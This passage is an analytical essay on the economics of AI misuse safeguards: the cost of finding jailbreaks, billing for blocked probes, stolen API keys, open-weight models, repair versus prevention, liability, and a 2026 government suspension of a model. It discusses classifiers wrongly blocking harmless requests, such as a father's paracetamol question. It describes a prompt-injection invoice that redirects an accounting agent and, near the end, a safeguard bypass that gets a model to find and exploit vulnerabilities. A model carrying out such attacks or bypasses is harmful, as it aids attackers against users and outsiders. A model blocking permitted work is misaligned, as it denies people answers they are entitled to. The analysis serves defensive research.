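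They also graded answers for detail and relevance, but not for accuracy. A jailbreak can make a model's answers worse, which makes a successful attack less valuable rather than more expensive. Anthropic found that some jailbreaks cut a model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, from 74% to as low as 32%. But Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss disappears as models become more capable, so labs can't rely on it.

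### Hours of expert work

Other estimates measure the attacker's time. UK AISI tested the biology safeguards of two systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the earlier system and over seven hours for the later one. At $150 an hour, the cost rose from $25 to about $1,050, and a novice would probably need far longer. Still, UK AISI had by then found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

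Anthropic's testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking its probe-based classifiers and found one high-risk jailbreak, which wasn't universal. At the same wage, that work would cost about $255,000. Some of those hours came from Anthropic's bounty program, so the testers may not have been equally skilled or efficient. The comparison with seven hours is rough, but it suggests a large increase in cost. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that breaking Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

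Much of the difference in models' resistance to attack comes from how hard companies work on their defenses. UK AISI found almost no relationship between resistance and a model's general ability, which accounted for only about 10% of the variation. Protection also varies by subject. According to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse. UK AISI found that jailbreaks for other subjects were often much easier to find. Averaging the effort of an attack across subjects would therefore hide a model's weak areas, which attackers can look for.

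### Charging for blocked probes

Billing for refused requests, as Anthropic does in biology and two other categories, raises *c*. Suppose an attacker sends 10,000 probes of 2,000 tokens each to Fable 5, and the classifier blocks them all. At $10 per million input tokens, the attacker pays $200. If the classifier has a false positive rate of 0.05%, an honest customer who sends 10,000 requests of the same length has five blocked and pays 10 cents for them.

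The attacker pays 2,000 times as much because the classifier blocks his requests 2,000 times as often. The charge relies on the classifier to distinguish him from the other customer, so it also repeats the classifier's mistakes. A toxicologist who has half of her 10,000 requests blocked pays $100, so her bill looks much more like the attacker's than the other customer's.

A $200 bill might stop a bored teenager, or someone who hopes to make $100 from a scam, but it would hardly deter a gang that expects $500,000 in ransom. To offset that ransom over 10,000 probes, Anthropic would have to charge $50 per refusal instead of 2 cents. The ordinary customer would then pay $250 for her five false positives, and the toxicologist would owe $250,000.

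The effect of the charge also depends on how the attacker works. Anthropic's testers made about 116 attempts an hour. At that pace, 10,000 probes take 86 hours. If the attacker values his time at $50 an hour, those hours cost him $4,300, and the $200 charge adds less than 5%. If software writes the probes, the $200 may be most of what he spends. Charging for refusals is therefore more useful against automated searches than against people typing.

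When an attacker uses stolen accounts, their owners get the bill. Suppose he buys stolen API keys for $20 each, and each one lasts for 2,000 probes before someone shuts it off. To send 10,000 probes, he needs five keys and pays $100, while their owners are billed $200 in total. If Anthropic charged $50 per refusal and refused every probe, the owners would owe $500,000 and he would still pay $100. Proof-of-work for email had the same weakness, since spammers could make other people's computers solve the puzzles.

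Shutting off stolen keys sooner raises the attacker's costs. If each key lasts for only 100 probes, he needs 100 keys, which cost $2,000 in total. The owners still pay for his probes, but each owner's bill falls from $40 to $2. Faster detection therefore helps both the owners and the people he planned to attack, whereas a higher charge only hurts the owners.

### Attackers who go elsewhere

Raising the cost of attacking one model may only send the attacker to another. Timm and colleagues warn that terrorists and other attackers could "shop around" for a model that will help them. In their cybersecurity tests, Grok 4.5 cost a frugal attacker $206, while Fable 5 cost over $14,200.

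Suppose a gang expects to make $20,000 from an attack with Fable's help, or $12,000 with Grok's. If finding a jailbreak costs $14,200 for Fable and $206 for Grok, the gang nets $5,800 with Fable and $11,794 with Grok. Fable's defenses make the gang use Grok, the weaker tool, but don't deter the attack. Outside parties are safer only to the extent that Grok does less damage. Once breaking Fable costs more than about $8,200, further spending on its defenses has no effect on this gang.

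Fallback has a similar effect within a single product. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 with its safeguards on did about as well on cybersecurity tasks as Opus 4.8, its fallback model. The attacker loses Fable 5's extra capability but may still get some help from Opus 4.8.

Open-weight models limit what any lab can achieve by deterrence. Their safeguards are often easy to remove, and nobody can ban users from copies they run on their own machines. So *B* is zero, *p* depends on the model's ability rather than on a filter, and *c* can be low. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of one long simulated attack at about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with the open DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's occasional refusals barely slowed the testers.

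The low prices partly reflect weaker models. DeepSeek's model did worse in the long simulation than a Claude model released seven months earlier, so a run that costs $1.19 may achieve less. But on tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek's model both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek's model cost 28 cents, so the open model is much cheaper for attacks within its ability.

UK AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, down from a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The newest closed models had moved further ahead by then, and it was unclear whether open models would catch up as quickly. A joint test by UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, found that Kimi K3, due for open release in late July 2026, was well below the most recent leading models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary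 Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2, and its safeguards didn't block any offensive work in the test.

Strong defenses on closed models can therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability by some months, but probably can't prevent it. UK AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer". It is useful mainly because software makers can use the best models to find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools.

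A filter can keep burdening honest users after it stops hindering attackers. If it blocks security work that an open model can do equally well, attackers use the open model while the filter still blocks defenders. Anthropic accounts for this in a draft scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks. The scale rates a jailbreak by how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily attackers could obtain it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to their existing tools gets the lowest rating, whatever its other scores.

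Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it then would have been rated severe, but every scanner now detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would rate zero. Anthropic applies similar reasoning to Fable 5's filter, which is meant to allow searches for flaws that other widely available models can find. But the filter's safety margin blocks a large fraction of this low-risk work, so it hinders security staff even in some cases where attackers can avoid it.

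Some attackers try to make a model's filters block honest users rather than to get the model's help. These measures do little to deter them.

### Mass attackers and determined ones

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, distinguish criminals who attack millions of low-value targets from those who put a lot of effort into a single valuable one. They use a simple equation for what an attack is worth to someone who wants money:

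$$\text{value} = (\text{profit per victim} \times \text{number of victims}) - \text{cost of developing the attack}$$

Small costs matter to mass attackers, as they did to spammers. Suppose a scammer uses a model to write a million personal messages. Each costs 0.2 cents to write and brings in 0.3 cents on average, so he makes $1,000. If filters and bans add another 0.2 cents per message, he loses $1,000 and has a reason to stop. The same increase adds only $1 to the costs of someone who needs 500 answers to break into a bank.

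A $14,200 search adds 1.4 cents to the cost of each of the scammer's million messages, which is far more than he can afford. If he could send a billion messages before anyone fixed the weakness, it would add only 0.0014 cents to each. The attacker who wants to rob the bank can't spread the cost because he has only one target, but if he expects to steal $2 million, $14,200 is less than 1% of his takings.

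Filters that stop only some requests do little to deter mass attackers with wide profit margins. Carlini and colleagues point out that if 10% of a criminal's attempts fail because the model makes things up, he loses only about 10% of the value. A filter that blocks 10% of his requests at random would have much the same effect. He keeps going until added costs or lost revenue use up his margin.

AI also makes the two groups less distinct. Tailoring an attack to each victim used to take too much human work to do on a large scale, but a model can now do some of that work. Carlini and colleagues had models search half a million Enron emails for sensitive information. This cost roughly $60 to $100, while an ordinary scanning tool cost $1.50. The models found about twice as many passwords, but they were worth paying for only if a password was worth more than 40 cents to the attacker.

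If defenses doubled the cost of the model in that example, a password would have to be worth about 80 cents. Input defenses may work well against attacks of this kind, because most of the attacker's expense is the model. But model prices are falling. Carlini and colleagues note that GPT-4o mini was more precise at this task than the original GPT-4, at a hundredth of the price. If prices keep dropping that fast, a defense that doubles an attacker's costs will not deter him for long, and he can also run an open-weight model.

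An attacker who isn't after money may be willing to spend everything he has, so his budget matters more than his expected profit. A cost of $14,200 could stop a lone attacker with $5,000, but a government could easily pay it.

### When faster repair deters better than prevention

A lab can also make an attack less profitable by shortening the time it works. Suppose a criminal can earn $500 a day from a universal jailbreak that costs $14,200 to find. He needs about 28 days to recover his costs. If the lab typically finds and fixes jailbreaks within two weeks, he can expect to earn at most $7,000 and lose money, even though the search is no harder.

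In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) work out how a defender should divide its money between prevention and repair. In a Stackelberg model, one side commits to a plan and the other sees it before responding. Here the defender chooses how fast to look for weaknesses (*m*) and how fast to repair them after an attacker gets in (*μ*). The attacker then decides how hard to search, and gets nothing if the defender finds the weakness first.

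The attacker earns *v* for each unit of time that he can use the weakness, and each unit of search effort costs him $c_A$ and has productivity *r*. A successful attack lasts 1/*μ* on average, so it is worth *v*/*μ*. His first bit of effort raises his chance of winning the race by *r*/*m* per unit. He stays out if that effort costs at least as much as it brings in, which gives the condition:

$$m\mu \ge \frac{vr}{c_A}$$

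The two speeds are multiplied together, so doubling the speed of repair deters the attacker as much as doubling the speed of prevention. Suppose both speeds are 1 and the threshold on the right is 4. The attacker then searches hard enough that he gets in half the time. The defender can deter him by quadrupling either speed or by doubling both.

A 1% increase in either speed has the same effect on the product, so the defender should spend its next dollar on whichever speed is cheaper to raise by 1%. If both speeds start at 1 and the threshold is 4, faster repair alone is the cheapest deterrent when a unit of repair speed costs at most a quarter as much as a unit of prevention. Prevention alone is cheapest when repair costs at least four times as much. Between those prices, the defender should buy some of each.

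In one of Majumdar and Chavan's examples, a unit of repair costs twice as much as a unit of prevention, and the threshold is about 6.7. Deterring the attacker costs 3.40 through prevention alone and 2.58 through a mix of the two, about a quarter less. Faster repair is worth buying in this example despite its higher unit cost, because prevention alone would have to become almost seven times as fast to deter the attacker.

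Sometimes deterrence costs more than it saves. When search effort is very cheap for the attacker, the threshold is so high that the defender does better to let attacks continue and limit their length. In the cheapest case that Majumdar and Chavan tested, the best plan deterred no one and put all the extra money into repair. Compared with a plan that could buy only prevention, it cut the expected time under attack from 0.79 to 0.30 units and the defender's total cost from 6.57 to 4.10.

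Defenders also finish repairs sooner when one fix covers a family of related attacks. Majumdar and Chavan consider a defender that finds attacks at random and repairs each one. With 1,000 equally likely attacks, finding and fixing them all one by one takes about 7,500 rounds on average. If the attacks fall into 50 families of 20 and each fix covers a whole family, it takes about 225 rounds. They assume in their proofs that later updates don't undo earlier fixes, which a lab would have to keep testing.

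The numbers in the model are illustrations, not measurements of real attacks. The model also leaves out honest users, whose losses would change the prices of prevention and repair. Stricter prevention blocks more of their requests, a loss that the lab's budget doesn't include. Faster repair requires staff and records of what users have asked, and keeping those records reduces their privacy somewhat. Where a filter makes many mistakes, counting honest users' losses would favor repair over prevention.

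The case for repair also depends on the attacker earning more the longer a weakness lasts. That fits a scammer, or a thief who sells access to stolen accounts. It fits poorly for someone who wants one set of instructions for a weapon, because closing the weakness an hour later doesn't take the instructions back. If he needs forty answers over two weeks, a fast response can still cut him off partway. But if a single answer is worth a fixed amount *V* to him, the condition for deterrence becomes:

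$$m \ge \frac{Vr}{c_A}$$

The speed of repair no longer affects the attacker's decision, so the lab can deter him only by finding the weakness first or by making his search more expensive.

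## Why the party that could prevent harm may not pay for it

The defender in Majumdar and Chavan's model pays for its defenses and also suffers the attacks it fails to stop. An AI lab pays for its classifiers, but the people who would die in a chemical attack or lose their savings to a scam may never have used the lab's model. Security economics, which applies economic theory to computer security, has spent about 25 years studying cases where one party pays for defenses and another is harmed when they fail.

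### Fraud at cash machines

*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) gives the example of fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that she was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless, and epidemics of fraud followed. American banks had much less fraud, even though they spent less on security.

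Protecting a system takes attention as well as money, and a company gives it that attention mainly to avoid its own losses. If somebody else bears the losses, the company takes less care and more attacks succeed. Anderson therefore expected problems wherever the party that could protect a system isn't the one that suffers when it fails.

*Security Economics* credits the economist Hal Varian with explaining why American banks spent less on security than British banks. He attributed the difference to moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the consequences. British banks spent more, but they spent it badly. A lab's safety budget is likewise weak evidence of safety, because the money may be spent badly. The comparison covers only a few countries, though, and their banks may have differed in other ways.

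Anderson also borrowed an example from Varian about attacks that flood a website with traffic from thousands of hijacked computers. A computer's owner might pay $100 for software that protects her own machine but is unlikely to pay even $1 to stop it from being used to attack Amazon. An API customer may likewise pay for protection against prompt injection, which could hijack its own agent, but skip a filter that stops its users from writing scam emails to strangers.

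Varian proposed charging the operators of the networks that the flood came from. The operators could then press their customers to install protection, or include it in the subscription. OpenAI applies similar pressure when it suspends an API customer for what one of that customer's users did.

### Three kinds of free riding

Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, examined systems that several parties can protect. Each party pays for its own effort, but all of them benefit, so each would like the others to do the work. The outcome depends on how their efforts combine.

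Sometimes protection depends on the parties' combined effort. Suppose an attacker wants to hijack an agent that an API customer has built on a lab's model. The lab can train the model to resist hostile instructions, and the customer can limit what the agent can do. If they make *x* units of effort in total, the attack succeeds with probability e^(−*x*). It always succeeds if neither makes an effort, and each unit removes about 63% of the remaining risk.

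A successful attack would cost the lab $20 million and the customer $5 million. A unit of defensive effort costs the lab $2 million and the customer $1 million. Each party wants to reduce the risk of a successful attack until it equals the party's cost per unit divided by its potential loss, which is 10% for the lab and 20% for the customer. The lab therefore does all the work, spending $4.6 million to reduce the risk to 10%, and the customer benefits without paying.

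If outside parties would also lose $75 million and can do nothing to prevent it, their losses don't change what the lab or the customer does. With $100 million now at stake in total, the best plan is for the customer to reduce the risk to 1%, since it can do the work more cheaply than the lab. This also costs $4.6 million, so the same spending would leave a tenth of the risk if the customer did the work on behalf of everyone.

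Labs usually choose first, because customers build on models that are already for sale, and this makes the problem worse. The lab can do nothing and leave the customer to reduce the risk to 20%. The lab then expects to lose $4 million, compared with $6.6 million if it does the work itself. In Varian's model, choosing in turn never makes the system safer than choosing at the same time, and here it doubles the risk.

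In other situations, safety depends on the weakest link. A person who wants help with a weapon can use any model capable of giving it, so the one with the poorest safeguards matters most. In Varian's model, the party with the least to gain from safety, relative to its costs, sets the level for everyone, and the others have no reason to do more. A careful app maker can't help much, because the attacker can use another app.

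Adding more parties makes a weakest-link system less reliable when their costs differ. If each of ten labs independently has a 90% chance of maintaining adequate safeguards, the chance that all ten do is about 35%. An open-weight model whose safeguards anyone can remove is a very weak link. But only models capable enough for the attacker's task matter, so the few labs with the most capable models can still protect outsiders until open models catch up. Most of the industry's risk management was voluntary in early 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, which left the least careful lab largely free to set its own standard.

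The remaining case is the best shot, where the single best effort protects everyone. If one lab uses its model to find a flaw in widely used software and the maintainers fix it, every user of that software is safer. Other labs and their customers can wait for someone else to do this work. An open-weight safety filter is similar, since one company can train it and thousands can download it. Open models used as filters are thus a shared resource, although open models are also a weak link when attackers misuse them.

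Varian also added an attacker whose effort cancels the defender's. The attacker gives up if the defender has the lower cost of effort per dollar at stake. In the example above, the customer's cost is 20 cents per dollar of its own possible loss, so an attacker with a cost of 10 cents per dollar of gain would keep going. If the customer also had to cover everybody else's losses, its cost would fall to 1 cent per dollar at stake, and the attacker would stop.

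### How much to spend

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much one company should spend to protect one set of information. Let *v* be the chance that an attack succeeds without extra spending, *L* the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that somebody attacks, and *S*(*z*) the chance of success after the company spends *z*. The company chooses *z* to maximize its net benefit:

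$$[v - S(z)]L - z$$

For two broad families of *S*, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best *z* is less than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss *vL*. The bound comes from diminishing returns. Each additional dollar removes less risk than the one before, so a company should stop long before it has spent the whole expected loss.

Suppose misuse of a model would cost the lab itself $2 million a year on average. If it spends *z* on defenses, the expected loss falls to:

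$$\frac{\$2\text{ million}}{1 + z/\$500{,}000}$$

The lab does best by spending $500,000, a quarter of the expected loss. That spending halves the risk, but a second $500,000 would reduce the expected loss by only another $333,000.

The bound holds only if the company faces a single threat and is indifferent to risk, so that it cares only about average losses. Even the first dollar of extra spending must help, with no fixed costs to pay first. The model also excludes catastrophic losses, so it is a poor guide to a lab's spending on safeguards against biological weapons.

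Even within the model, 37% isn't a universal limit. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson kept the original conditions but chose a different *S* and found cases where a company should spend up to 50% of the expected loss. When he relaxed one condition on how smoothly returns diminish, the share could get arbitrarily close to 100%. In his examples, returns stay nearly constant until the spending almost eliminates the threat. If a defense worked like that and cost slightly less than the expected loss, a company should buy nearly all of it.

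The calculation so far covers only the lab's own losses. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015), in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms*, added the harm to others and found that the best level of spending rises by at most 37% of that expected harm. Suppose the same misuse also costs outside parties $48 million a year on average, bringing the total loss to $50 million. The best level of spending is then $4.5 million, which removes 90% of the risk. Raising spending from $500,000 to $4.5 million saves $20 million, but the lab would gain only $800,000 of that, so it stops at $500,000.

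### Time that nobody pays for

These budgets leave out the time users lose to defenses. A lab can make its spending look efficient by choosing a defense that is cheap to run but tedious to use. Anderson described a similar case in software, where Microsoft attracted developers by leaving most of the support costs to users. He cited an estimate that these costs greatly exceeded the company's turnover.

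In a 2009 paper, *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities*, Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley argued that it is usually rational for users to ignore security warnings and advice, though security experts often call them lazy for it. His reason was that the effort of following the advice outweighs the harm the attacks would do them. He calculated that if Americans spent a minute a day checking web addresses for signs of fraud, the time would be worth about 100 times as much as all the losses from that kind of fraud.

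The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent that asks for permission. Ten five-second interruptions a day take about five hours of a user's time a year. For 10 million users whose time is worth $20 an hour, that costs about $1 billion a year. If the interruptions prevent $100 million of theft a year, they cost ten times what they save. The agent's maker may still prefer them, because a theft can bring bad publicity while five seconds of clicking doesn't. Users will probably start approving everything without reading it, and then the interruptions won't prevent much theft.

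### Why a lab can block too little or too much

A lab may therefore ignore part of the harm from misuse and part of the harm from blocking. The effect on its filter depends on which it ignores more.

As with the safety margin, let *H* be the harm from answering a harmful request and *B* the value of answering a harmless one. Society should block a request when its probability *p* of being harmful is above the threshold given earlier:

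$$p > \frac{B}{B + H}$$

Now suppose the lab bears only a share μ of the lost value, for instance through cancelled subscriptions, and a share λ of the harm, for instance through lawsuits or bad publicity. It compares its share of the expected harm, λ*pH*, with its share of the expected value, μ(1 − *p*)*B*, so it blocks when:

$$p > \frac{\mu B}{\mu B + \lambda H}$$

The table uses *B* = $1 and *H* = $1,000.

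| Who decides | Share of lost value (μ) | Share of harm (λ) | Blocks when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 1 | 1 | 0.10% |
| Lab that bears little of the harm | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.99% |
| Lab that bears half of the harm | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.02% |
| Lab that bears equal shares | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10% |

With λ = 0.01, the lab blocks too little. If 1,000 requests each have a 0.5% chance of being harmful, answering them all causes $5,000 of expected harm and provides $995 of value, so blocking them is better for society. The lab answers them because it counts only $50 of the harm and about $100 of the value.

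With λ = 0.5, the lab blocks too much. If 10,000 requests each have a 0.05% chance of being harmful, answering them provides $9,995 of value and again causes $5,000 of harm, so society should allow them. But the lab counts only $2,500 of the harm and about $1,000 of the value, so it blocks them all.

Only the ratio of μ to λ affects the threshold. A lab that bears a tenth of each cost will therefore choose the threshold society would want, but it will spend too little on improving the classifier. If a new classifier would save everyone a total of $10 million a year and costs $3 million a year, the lab saves only $1 million a year and won't build it.

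The two shares also vary by subject. An offensive joke may do little harm but embarrass the lab in the press, in which case λ could exceed 1. A disaster could cost more than the lab is worth. If a lab worth $50 billion contributes to $1 trillion of damage, its owners can lose at most 5% of that. This suggests labs may be too strict about embarrassing answers and too lax about catastrophic ones, unless they care about harm for reasons other than money. Fable 5's broad biology filter is evidence that a lab can be strict about catastrophic misuse too.

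Charging for blocked requests lowers μ, which gives a lab slightly more reason to block.

### Buyers who can't tell which defense is better

Customers could correct some of this by paying more for models with better defenses, but only if they can identify them. Anderson used George Akerlof's 1970 argument about used cars to explain why this is difficult. Suppose a market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, or "lemons", worth $1,000 each. Sellers know which is which, but buyers don't. Buyers will pay only $2,000, the average value, so the owners of good cars refuse to sell. Once buyers realize that only lemons are for sale, the price falls to $1,000.

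A bank buying an AI agent could face the same problem. Suppose strong protection against prompt injection is worth $30,000 a year to the bank and costs the vendor $24,000, while weak protection is worth $10,000 and costs $5,000. If the bank can't tell them apart and thinks each is equally likely, it will pay at most $20,000. A vendor with strong protection loses money at that price, so it leaves the market or weakens its product. The bank ends up with weak protection even though it would have paid enough for strong protection had it been able to identify it.

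This argument applies to defenses that protect the buyer. Many customers wouldn't pay extra for a filter that protects strangers, even if they could measure its effectiveness perfectly.

Customers can also see false positives more easily than missed attacks. An app maker can count false positives in its first week, since its users complain about them, but it may not discover a successful injection for months, if ever. Customers' choices therefore put more pressure on labs to reduce false positives than to catch more attacks.

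Labs can try to signal quality, for example by publishing test results. In *Cyber Risk and Security Investment* (2024), a Bank of Canada model, firms use such signals to attract clients who can't observe their security spending, but the firms still spend too little. In the model, a regulator can correct this by setting a minimum level of spending or by shifting the burden of attacks from clients to firms.

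Testing helps only if the tester has the right incentives. Anderson compared two systems for certifying secure products. Under the Orange Book, the US government evaluated products that it would rely on. Under the later Common Criteria, the vendor chose and paid the evaluator, so the vendor could shop around for the one that asked the fewest questions. Anderson worked on about half a dozen disputed cases, and none had a satisfactory outcome.

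A lab's system card has a similar weakness, because the lab chooses what to test and what to publish. Tests by governments or independent researchers can be more trustworthy, but they can also leave buyers unable to compare the best products. For example, FAR.AI's cost estimates separated Grok and Gemini from the two strongest models, but the two strongest had the same lower bound of $14,200.

### One lab and several competing customers

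*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes a theoretical market in which a single lab sells a model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The chatbot cuts a firm's costs but sometimes does damage, for instance by giving customers bad legal advice about cancellations. The lab first decides how much to invest in safety. Then each firm bargains with the lab over the fee it will pay, decides how much to add to the lab's safety work, and competes for sales.

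The most important assumption is that only the firms bear the costs of accidents. The lab pays no damages and its reputation doesn't suffer, so its only reason to invest in safety is that firms will pay more for a safer model.

Let *n* be the lab's investment and *k* a firm's own, measured in examples used for safety training. Each firm's cost per unit sold is:

$$a + \frac{b}{(k + n^{\rho})^{\beta}}$$

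Here *a* is the cost that remains with perfect training, *b* is the size of the safety problem, and β sets how quickly more examples reduce it. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the lab's general examples suit a firm's product less well than the firm's own examples do. But the lab's work helps every firm at once.

Tsoy found that competition makes the firms invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. It counts those sales as a gain, although for the industry as a whole they are mostly a transfer. If there are *m* firms and γ measures how similar their products are, from 0 to 1, a firm values a given cut in its costs more than the industry does by a factor of:

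$$\frac{2 + \gamma(m-2)}{2 - \gamma}$$

With five firms and γ = 0.5, the factor is about 2.3. If β is 1, each firm then aims for about 53% more safety training than would maximize the industry's profit.

In the same example, Tsoy calculated that the firms still fall about 3% short of the safety level that is best for firms and consumers together, before counting any harm that accidents do to consumers. Adding competitors can also reduce safety. Going from two firms to five lowers the level each firm aims for by about 17%, because each sells less and so gains less from cutting its costs.

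The lab may invest too little, because it pays for all of its safety work but gets only part of the benefit through fees. Suppose ρ is 0.5, the firms also invest, and the lab has enough bargaining power to capture half of the gain. If it charges a flat subscription, it invests a quarter of what would be best for the industry. If it charges by the token, as labs usually do for API access, it invests about 18% of that amount in the five-firm example. The firms make up the difference with their own training, so the chatbots end up equally safe, but the industry pays for similar work several times over. As a group, the firms would gain by paying the lab to do more, but each one bargains separately.

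Moving an existing liability from the firms to the lab might achieve little. In the model, the lab raises its fees to cover the new cost, and investment and profits stay the same, just as the textbook model of a tax gives the same outcome whether buyers or sellers are taxed. Adding a new liability can increase investment, but it also makes the product less profitable.

Tsoy's results apply to some input defenses better than others. In the analysis, firms face fines and lose reputation when accidents happen, which is realistic for a chatbot that insults customers or follows injected instructions. The analysis excludes catastrophic risks, and an API customer would probably bear very little of the harm if someone used its app to plan a chemical attack. Tsoy also assumes that more safety training never makes an AI model less useful, so the analysis doesn't count the harmless requests that a filter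 blocks.

### A weak rule that makes a product less safe

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) found in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a minimum safety standard can reduce safety if it applies only to the companies that adapt a model for particular uses. The lab that developed the model knows these companies must meet the standard regardless, so it can cut its own safety work and leave them to make up the shortfall.

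For example, in a simplified version of the economic model, a lab builds an AI model, and an app maker improves it and sells the product. Each point of safety in the finished product brings in $4 million, which the two companies split equally. Each company's cost in millions of dollars is the square of the number of points it adds, so each additional point costs more than the last.

Without any rule, each company adds one point, so the product has a safety of 2 and each company makes a profit of $3 million. Now suppose a regulator requires the app maker to reach 1.9, which the product already exceeds. If the lab adds nothing, the app maker has to add 1.9 points instead of the one it would otherwise choose, and the lab still gets its share of the revenue.

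| Rule | Points added by lab | Points added by app maker | Final safety | Lab's profit | App maker's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | $3.00 million | $3.00 million |
| App maker must reach 1.9 | 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | $3.80 million | $0.19 million |
| Lab must reach 1.2, app maker 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | $3.36 million | $3.36 million |

The weak rule makes the product less safe and costs the app maker $2.81 million, while the lab gains only $0.80 million. Rules for both companies make the product safer, and both companies earn more than they did without any rule. Each wanted the other to do more, and the rules bind both to do so. Laufer and colleagues found both effects across a wide range of settings, including when the companies bargain over how to share the revenue.

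Tsoy didn't find this backfiring effect, and attributes the difference to the earlier model's cost curve and its simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. In Tsoy's model, the firms always top up the lab's work to the same final level, so a rule that requires less than that level changes nothing. In the example above, the app maker adds one point to whatever the lab provides, so when the lab stops its own work, the product gets worse until it reaches the legal minimum. Which model is more realistic depends on how API customers respond when a lab weakens its safeguards, and neither paper measures that.

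### Charging whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply

One proposed solution from the economics of accident law is to make the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply, pay for it. Varian showed that this rule works when protection depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. In the earlier example of the hijacked agent, a court or regulator would charge the API customer for everyone else's losses if the attack succeeded. The customer would then have $100 million at stake and would reduce the risk to 1%.

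But Varian also repeated the legal scholar Steven Shavell's warning that the rule is correct only in rather special circumstances. In the weakest-link case, one party's extra care is useless unless the others match it. Varian's solution is a negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of care and anyone who falls below it pays. A victim who expects full compensation also has no reason to be careful.

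The rule is fairly easy to apply when somebody asks a model how to make a chemical weapon. The user wants to cause the harm, and his victims can't prevent it. The app's maker could build a filter but probably has no chemists. The lab can build one classifier for everybody. If 1,000 API customers each repeated the $150,000 of outside testing that Anthropic paid for, they would spend $150 million to learn roughly the same things.

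The lab is therefore the least-cost avoider for its own model. But charging only that lab wouldn't protect the victims if the user can get the same help from another company's model. This is a weakest-link problem, so a standard of care for every capable lab fits better than a charge on one. Even a shared standard can't bind somebody who has already downloaded an open model.

It is much harder to name one least-cost avoider when the prompt injection is in a customer's own document, such as a supplier's invoice containing hidden instructions to an accounting agent. The customer knows that the invoice came from outside and that the agent has no need to send money without approval. The lab knows how the model responds to hostile text. Suppose the customer faces ten such attacks a year. Each has a 10% chance of succeeding, and a successful attack does $100,000 of damage. The lab can cut the success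 rate to 2% with training that costs $500 per customer, and the customer can cut the damage to $5,000 by spending $1,000 to restrict the agent.

| Who acts | Spending per year | Expected loss per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Lab only | $500 | $20,000 | $20,500 |
| Customer only | $1,000 | $5,000 | $6,000 |
| Both | $1,500 | $1,000 | $2,500 |

If only one party can be liable, it should be the customer. But the lab would then have no legal reason to spend $500 on training that saves $4,000. The customer could offer to pay for the training, but it can't easily check whether the lab has done it well. Holding both to a standard of care would be better, if a court can work out what each should have done.

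The rule is hardest to apply to a harmless medical question. Suppose a toddler has just been found with an open bottle of paracetamol. Her father asks how much is dangerous, and a classifier blocks the question because it mistakes it for one about poisoning someone. The harm here comes from the missing answer. The father can often avoid most of the harm from a single block by rewording the question or calling a poison line, which might take him two minutes and is far less work than retraining a classifier.

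The answer changes when the same mistake happens a million times a year. Two minutes lost to each wrongful block, valued at $20 an hour, add up to about $667,000, without counting any children who get treatment late. If the lab can fix the classifier for $200,000, it is the least-cost avoider, and a charge of 67 cents per wrongful block would give it enough reason to make the fix. But no father will file a claim for 67 cents, while a family whose child is poisoned with a model's help has a much stronger reason to sue. A lab that responds only to claims will therefore see a large λ and a tiny μ, and will keep blocking the question.

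## Liability, government orders and competition as reasons to deploy defenses

Lawsuits come after a harm, but a government can act before one occurs. The US government did this in June 2026, when it put export controls on Claude Fable 5 three days after its release.

### The suspension of Fable 5

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the US, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

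The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers' technique got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's first statement described the method as essentially asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws.

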